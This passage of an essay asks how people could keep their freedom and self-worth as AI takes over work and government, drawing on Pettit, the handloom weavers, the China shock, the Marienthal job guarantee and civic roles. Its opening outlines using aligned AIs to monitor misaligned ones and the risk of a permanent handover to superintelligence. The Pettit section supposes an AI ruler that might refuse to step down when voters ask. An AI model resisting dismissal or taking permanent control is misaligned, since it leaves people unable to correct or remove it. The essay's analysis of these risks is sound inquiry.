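Mowshowitz makes this complaint about all the companies. He thinks most of their leaders know people don't want a handover, but have no better plan. He considers every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, either worse or too unstable to last. One of his examples is a proposal by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, who wants people to use aligned AIs to monitor other AIs and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak says we are not on course to manage this. It would also require a cap on the speed of progress, and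 he doesn't know of a good way to impose one.

Parekh prefers billions of AIs working for eight billion people to one or two running everything, which would avoid a single ruler. But if each person's AI made better decisions than its owner, people who overruled their AIs would tend to lose money and influence to people who didn't, and people could end up disempowered one at a time.

Mowshowitz is probably right that no one has described an arrangement that would keep people in charge of superintelligence forever. A limit has to hold every year, because a permanent handover has to happen only once. If a treaty had a 5% chance of collapsing in each decade, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting one century and only an 8% chance of lasting five centuries. Those odds are poor for anyone who wants a permanent solution, but better for the translator, whose daughter and granddaughter could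 live most of their lives in the first century. People could also use that time to look for an arrangement that lasts.

### Would a kind master still be a master?

Philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom implies that people might not be free under an AI that made the decisions, even if it was wise and kind and left everyone to live as they liked. On a more common view, they would be as free as ever because nobody would be interfering with them. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that freedom is the absence of domination, and that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at his own discretion. A slave with a kind master may do as she pleases all day, but only because he lets her, so for Pettit she isn't free.

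Pettit argues that a state can tax and punish people without dominating them if they control it on equal terms. He suggests that citizens are free in relation to one another if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. This is very close to recognition self-respect. It also answers Millidge better than any count of how often one vote decides an election, because the typical worker's vote, though tiny, counts as much as the banker's.

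The table applies Pettit's idea to four ways AI might come to make decisions. Its judgements are inferences, since Pettit was writing about people.

| Arrangement | The translator's own life | Society's direction | Does anyone dominate her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises and elected people decide | She decides | People decide, provided they understand the advice | No, if voters can remove the politicians |
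| AI governs and voters can dismiss it | She decides, within the law | AI decides, but people can overrule it | No, if it couldn't refuse to go |
| AI governs permanently and kindly | She decides, because the AI allows it | AI decides | Yes |
| Institutions slowly stop needing people | Depends on her income | Possibly nobody decides | Not necessarily |

The condition in the second row is the hardest to meet. A superintelligence might step down if voters asked, but unless they could force it to, they would again depend on its goodwill. They would also need to be able to run the country afterwards, and people who hadn't governed for fifty years might not know how. The last row shows a limit of Pettit's idea. Domination requires someone who dominates, but in a gradual disempowerment people could lose just as much control to markets and institutions that nobody steers.

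Defenders of handover can reasonably draw on critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who argue that our freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so power that nobody will ever use hardly matters. A truly aligned AI would not lose its temper, or die and leave people to a cruel heir, as a human master might. Dominated people also learn to flatter their masters and hide their opinions, which damages their self-respect, but nobody would need to flatter a ruler whose kindness never varied.

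Many religious believers think they live under an all-powerful and benevolent God, and they draw much of their sense of worth from this rather than feeling humiliated by it. They might object that God, unlike an AI, wasn't made by a company. Still, their example suggests that people can respect themselves under a power they don't control. An AI ruler could also free some people from the control of others. For example, a wife whose husband controls the money would gain a great deal if the AI provided an income he couldn't touch and a police force that always came.

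Recognition self-respect could therefore survive a benevolent AI government for many people, especially if it treated them all as equals. Its critics have a stronger objection, which is that the reply to Pettit works only if the AI's goodwill is completely reliable, and nobody knows how to verify that. If people were wrong about it, they would have no way to correct the mistake. Some people would also lose a source of appraisal self-respect whatever the AI was like. A councillor who spent ten years getting a bridge built can be proud of it in a way she couldn't be if an AI had decided to give it to her town.

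How people came to hand decisions over to AI would also matter. If they voted for it after a long debate, they would at least have made that decision themselves. But John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people cannot use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. A permanent handover would also bind people who never voted on it. A voter might be content to let a machine govern for the rest of her life, but her granddaughter would need its permission to reverse the decision.

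## What could help people keep their self-worth during the change?

Large economic changes have usually been hardest on people in mid-career. Britain's handloom weavers and the American factory workers who competed with Chinese imports after 2000 are two of the best-documented cases. People who grow up under AI rule may dislike it, but they won't have spent twenty years learning a trade that machines then took over.

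### A trade that looked best just before it failed

In the 1780s, British spinning mills began to produce huge amounts of cheap cotton yarn, which increased the demand for weavers. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017), a weaver near Manchester earned about 70% of a building labourer's wage in 1768, but from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned about a third more than labourers. By the early nineteenth century, one in ten British men wove cotton.

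Hand weavers' high pay also made it worth building a machine to replace them, so high pay is a poor sign that a trade is safe. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 was slow, averaging 35 passes of the shuttle a minute against a good weaver's 65. Allen calculates that it could still make money because hand weaving had become so expensive. If weavers had kept earning 70% of a labourer's wage, the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to make money, a speed inventors didn't reach until around 1820. In Ulster, where labour was cheap, manufacturers kept weaving linen by hand until wages rose after the Famine.

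| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed in the 1820s, well before most of them left the trade. By mid-century, a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a handloom weaver. The new power-loom jobs went largely to women, whom the mill owners paid less.

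It was sensible for a father to train his son as a weaver in 1805, but the son would have been in his thirties when his pay collapsed. A boy born in 1830 had no memory of being a well-paid weaver. He could see that the trade was finished and learn another, and he started work at about the time real wages in Britain began to rise.

The slow decline of weaving helped boys who could still choose another trade more than men who were already weavers. The number of weavers fell by almost three-quarters between 1832 and 1845, too fast for old age and death to explain, so many must have left in mid-career. Those who stayed worked for less and less pay, perhaps hoping that prices would recover. A trade that ends in a single year does more damage at once, but its workers don't waste ten years waiting for it to recover.

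The economist David Ricardo, whose principle of comparative advantage offers some comfort to workers, became less confident about machinery. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) think one likely reason was what he learned about power looms while serving on a parliamentary committee on poor relief. Ricardo wrote in a private letter that if machines could do all the work people did, there would be "no demand for labor".

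### Places recover before people do

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the United States surged. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2016 that America lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to competition from Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011.

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed American workers from 2000 to 2019. The areas most exposed to Chinese imports began to recover after 2010 and eventually gained more jobs than they had lost. But the new jobs mostly went to other people, especially young adults and immigrants starting their first American jobs. Many were in shops, restaurants, clinics and schools, which pay relatively little. The former factory workers were more likely to stop working or take lower-paid work, and less likely to move to another area.

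In an earlier study, from 2014, Autor and colleagues compared manufacturing workers in industries with high exposure to Chinese imports (the 75th percentile) and low exposure (the 25th). Between 1992 and 2007, the high-exposure workers earned less in total than the low-exposure workers, by 46% of a year's pay. This average includes people who kept their jobs, so those who lost them presumably did much worse.

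Other economists have linked import competition to poorer health and to more deaths from risky behaviour. The clearest figures on job loss and death come from Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter's study of men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the year after the job loss, the men's death rate was 50 to 100% higher than expected, and twenty years later it was still 10 to 15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die one to one and a half years early. People who lose their jobs also lose income, standing and often health insurance, so we can't tell how many of these deaths had anything to do with self-worth.

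The young people who came later suffered less, even though their jobs were no better than the old factory jobs, partly because they had less to lose. A 22-year-old who starts work at a clinic compares herself with other 22-year-olds, while a 50-year-old machinist who finds work in a shop compares it with his old job. This suggests that the translator's daughter will probably have an easier time than the translator.

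It also suggests that help should go to people as well as to places. A new business park might have revived a factory town without employing any of the former factory workers. These towns recovered because employers still wanted people for other work, and that might not be true after general AI. The weavers also had about thirty years, while most workers in *AI 2040* have about five, even with a treaty that delays superintelligence.

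### A job guarantee in Marienthal

In October 2020, Austria's public employment service began guaranteeing a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that contains Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme as an experiment, which they describe in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history, and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when the early group had jobs and the late group was still waiting.

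Participants first had about eight weeks of training. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most worked for a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, tailoring and renovation. They could refuse without losing their benefits, yet everyone who was offered a job after the training accepted it. The early group's income averaged €1,280 a month, €392 more than the late group's.

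The table gives the other main results on scales from 0 to 1. The last column shows the probability that the early group would have had an advantage at least this large if the programme had made no difference.

| Outcome | Early group | Late group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic security | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.4% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
| Being active | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
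| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61% |

Participants clearly felt more secure, and they probably felt that others valued them more. The evidence that the jobs gave structure to their days is weak, as it was in the Rohingya camps. Only about 20 people in each group answered these questions, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

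Working didn't make people place themselves higher in society than those who were still waiting. But Kasy and Lehner surveyed unemployed people in similar towns that had no guarantee, and in 2022 their average status score was 0.47, compared with 0.61 for participants. Even in 2021, the late group scored higher than people in the other towns, so the promise of a job may have raised their view of their own status before they did any work. The difference may instead reflect who answered in the other towns, where only about a third responded, compared with roughly three-quarters in Gramatneusiedl. The status question also described the bottom of society as people with the least respected jobs "or no job", which encourages anyone with a job to place themselves higher.

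The gains in security and in the benefits of work lasted into the second year. The programme raised public spending by €242 a month for each participant, or 28%. It didn't get many people into ordinary jobs. Over three and a half years, participants worked 771 days on average, 556 of them in subsidised jobs, compared with 216 days in the other towns. That result is disappointing for a government that expects ordinary jobs to return, but it might be quite good after general AI, when they may not.

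The experiment can't separate the effect of working from the effect of an extra €392 a month. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the money explains most of the gains, and the Rohingya experiment, which did separate the two, supports their view. A guaranteed job mainly meets the need to matter, provided the work is of some use. Werner joined at 60, after applying for more than 600 jobs in three years. He went to work with the local museum, documenting the history of Marienthal.

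### A shorter week for people who still have jobs

In July 2025 the sociologist Wen Fan and colleagues published the largest trial so far of a four-day week without a pay cut. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that 2,896 people took part, at 141 companies in six English-speaking countries. Each company first spent about eight weeks cutting out things like unnecessary meetings, so that people could do the same work in 80% of the time. Actual weekly hours fell by less than 20%, from about 39 to 34, according to Refractor.

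Six months into a trial of a shorter work week, employees reported less burnout and better mental and physical health than people at companies that had kept their usual hours. They were also more satisfied with their jobs and their own performance. The employees whose own hours fell the most also improved the most. The gains remained a year after the trial began, and more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week.

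The companies had volunteered, and HealthDay (2025) notes that they may already have cared more than most about their employees' well-being. All the results were self-reported, and employees who hoped to keep their Fridays off had a reason to answer positively. The researchers want randomised trials.

Feeling better at one's job serves the need for competence, and a free day leaves more time for friends, but the trial didn't measure self-worth. It also didn't test Keynes's idea of sharing out the remaining work. If output per hour had stayed the same, the companies would have needed about 15% more staff to make up for the lost hours. Instead, they worked more efficiently, which benefited their employees but didn't help people without jobs.

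### More ways to be respected

For *The Dignity of Working Men* (2000), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed 150 men without college degrees around New York and Paris. Many judged people by whether they worked hard, told the truth and looked after their families. By these standards, they saw themselves as equal to richer men, and often as better.

Lamont argues that American society now gives too much weight to money and professional success, a standard most people are bound to fall short of. She wants society to esteem people for more things, including caring for others, creativity and solidarity. This would support appraisal self-respect by giving people more things they could reasonably be proud of. She also wants people to treat one another as equals whatever they achieve, which would support recognition self-respect.

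Societies can change in this way. Lamont, Matthew Clair and Caitlin Daniel compared several stigmatised groups in a 2016 article and found that the stigma of HIV had fallen a great deal, while that of obesity had hardly fallen at all. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought AIDS might be God's punishment for immoral sexual behaviour fell from 43% in 1987 to 23% in 2007. Doctors, lawyers and activists had argued that patients weren't to blame and that anyone could catch the virus. Experts disagreed about the causes of obesity, and much of the public still saw it as a failure of willpower.

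People who lose their jobs to AI are better placed than either group to keep their self-worth, because nobody would seriously blame a translator for being slower than a computer. But while job losses are scattered, neighbours could say that a better translator would have kept her clients.

But removing a stigma, such as that of HIV, doesn't give people anything to be proud of. Lamont's working men also respected people partly for getting up every morning and earning a living. People without jobs could still meet some of the men's other standards, such as honesty and looking after their parents. A government could encourage this by giving full-time carers a pension and an official status of their own, though it can't make their neighbours respect them.

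### What experts recommend

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed 386 technology experts. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years, and 45% thought people would be only a little resilient to that change, or not resilient at all. The respondents were not a random sample, so the figures describe only those who chose to answer and are more useful as a source of ideas than as a forecast.

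Many of the experts want institutions to change instead of leaving people to cope through "grit". They recommend local citizens' assemblies, places where people can meet, and areas of work where businesses ban AI. They also want schools to teach "existential literacy", by which they mean that students understand how technology shapes their goals and identity, and make their own decisions.

One respondent, Nigel Cameron, predicts that governments will keep employment rates looking high by steadily lowering the retirement age. This might help people keep their self-worth, as retirement helped the unemployed Germans. Letting a 55-year-old factory worker retire on a respectable pension could be kinder than sending him on a fourth retraining course, but it wouldn't help his children, who would be too young to retire.

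Nobody has properly tested whether a different kind of schooling would protect people who never have a job. The closest example is Denmark's folk high schools, which since 1844 have taught adults subjects such as history, music and crafts, mostly without exams or grades. A school like this could help pupils develop a demanding skill and find others who appreciate it, which Rawls saw as the two supports for a person's sense that their plans are worth carrying out. But most Danish students go on to a job or a degree, and a teenager who expected neither might well question the point of learning crafts.

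Schools could help by letting pupils do things that other people rely on. A fifteen-year-old who teaches a younger child to read learns what being useful feels like, and she can see whether the child is learning. If schools wait until employers have stopped hiring, they will have to persuade pupils who already suspect that adults are keeping them busy that this work is useful.

### When a role feels like charity

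Other proposals would give adults civic or care work with real responsibility. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population met between 2016 and 2018 to consider several issues, including the constitutional ban on abortion. They recommended changing it, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove it. Civic work like this supports recognition self-respect because members take part as citizens, not for their skill. Care roles support mattering more directly when, for example, an old man is waiting for a particular person to visit on Tuesday.

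The philosopher Jon Elster raised a serious objection to such schemes in a 1988 essay on the right to work. He argued that people get self-esteem from a job because somebody values what it produces. If they know the state created the job mainly to give them self-esteem, it won't. For example, a man who learns that his employer throws away his reports every evening won't feel better about the work if he is told that writing them was good for him.

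Gramatneusiedl is some evidence against the strongest version of this. Everyone there knew that the employment service had created the jobs for the unemployed, and participants still felt more recognised. But although the jobs were created to help the workers, they were also useful to other people. Participants planted a garden where anyone could pick free vegetables, and two of them looked after the animals at a centre that offers therapy to children, so the centre could help more children. Sociologists from Vienna who interviewed participants concluded that the benefits depended on purposeful work.

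Elster's objection becomes much stronger once a machine can do the same work better. The children at the therapy centre would be no worse off if robots fed the animals, and the workers would know it. Two tests may help tell a real role from a charitable one. Doing the work badly should have consequences for somebody, and there should be a reason for a person to do it besides the worker's feelings.

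A citizens' assembly passes both tests. Its members can make a foolish recommendation, and they are answering a question about what people in their country want to live with. A jury is a harder case because, if a machine were much better at telling who was guilty, keeping human juries would send innocent people to prison so that jurors could feel like citizens. It would make more sense to let machines weigh the evidence and let people decide what the law should forbid.

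Care work passes when the other person wants the visitor's company as well as the help. The old man may not care who changes his light bulbs, but he may care a great deal that a neighbour chose to spend the afternoon with him. Most of this would be lost if a scheme sent him a different stranger each week or stopped after a year. Stopping could also harm him, as suggested by the experiment in which retirement home residents declined after their student visitors stopped coming, so a modest permanent scheme would be better than a generous pilot.

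### Tools that leave people the deciding part

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue that developers should favour AI that works like a tool and strengthens people's autonomy over AI that acts on its own. They blame AI's current direction on an economy that pursues endless growth, and they want communities to treat AI as a shared resource and decide together which kinds to adopt.

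Tools like these would serve people's needs for autonomy and competence. The experiment with imagined AI colleagues that kept taking the initiative gives some indirect support for such tools. The translator might use a program that offered three versions of a difficult sentence, explained how each would sound to an English reader, and let her choose. She would still be translating, rather than spending the day approving finished drafts.

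Customers, however, may prefer the finished drafts, and AI agents appeal to people partly because they need so little attention. The person's role in deciding would also be a formality if the program's first choice were always the best one. Tools like this are therefore most promising for decisions that depend on what somebody wants, such as how a novel should sound or what a family should do with its garden.

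### Limits that only work together

A translator who decides to work without AI will lose her clients to one who uses it, even if both would prefer to work without it. A rule that binds everyone solves this problem, as the ban on computer help does in chess. O'Neill and colleagues call for democratic decisions about technology for similar reasons, and the bans on AI that the Elon experts recommend would be rules of this kind.

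The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, have lived under such limits for generations. Each church district decides which technologies its members may use by considering how they would affect families and neighbours. Many districts keep telephones out of the house but allow one in a shed. Members sell furniture and food to outsiders, many of whom like that these are handmade, and they depend on one another for help with barns and harvests. Few other arrangements do as much to help people feel that they matter. But this one also requires the kind of conformity found in Boston's West End, and relatives may shun people who break the rules after baptism.

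A whole country would find it harder to agree, and more of its people would pay for rules they hadn't wanted. Suppose a city reserved 1,000 jobs translating official letters, at €40,000 a year each, when software could do the work for almost nothing. Taxpayers would spend €40 million a year, and immigrants would wait longer for their letters. The city could instead pay the same people the same money and let them translate poems. The translators would lose little, because they would already have known that nobody needed them to translate the letters.

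This objection is weaker when the people who use a service also want the limits. Parents in a town might vote to keep human teachers even after seeing what it costs and how well the software teaches. A teacher there would have good evidence that people want her, much more than if a ministry had kept her on to meet a jobs target. Older research that O'Neill and colleagues cite found that automatable jobs tend to be less satisfying, so there is no reason to protect every task.
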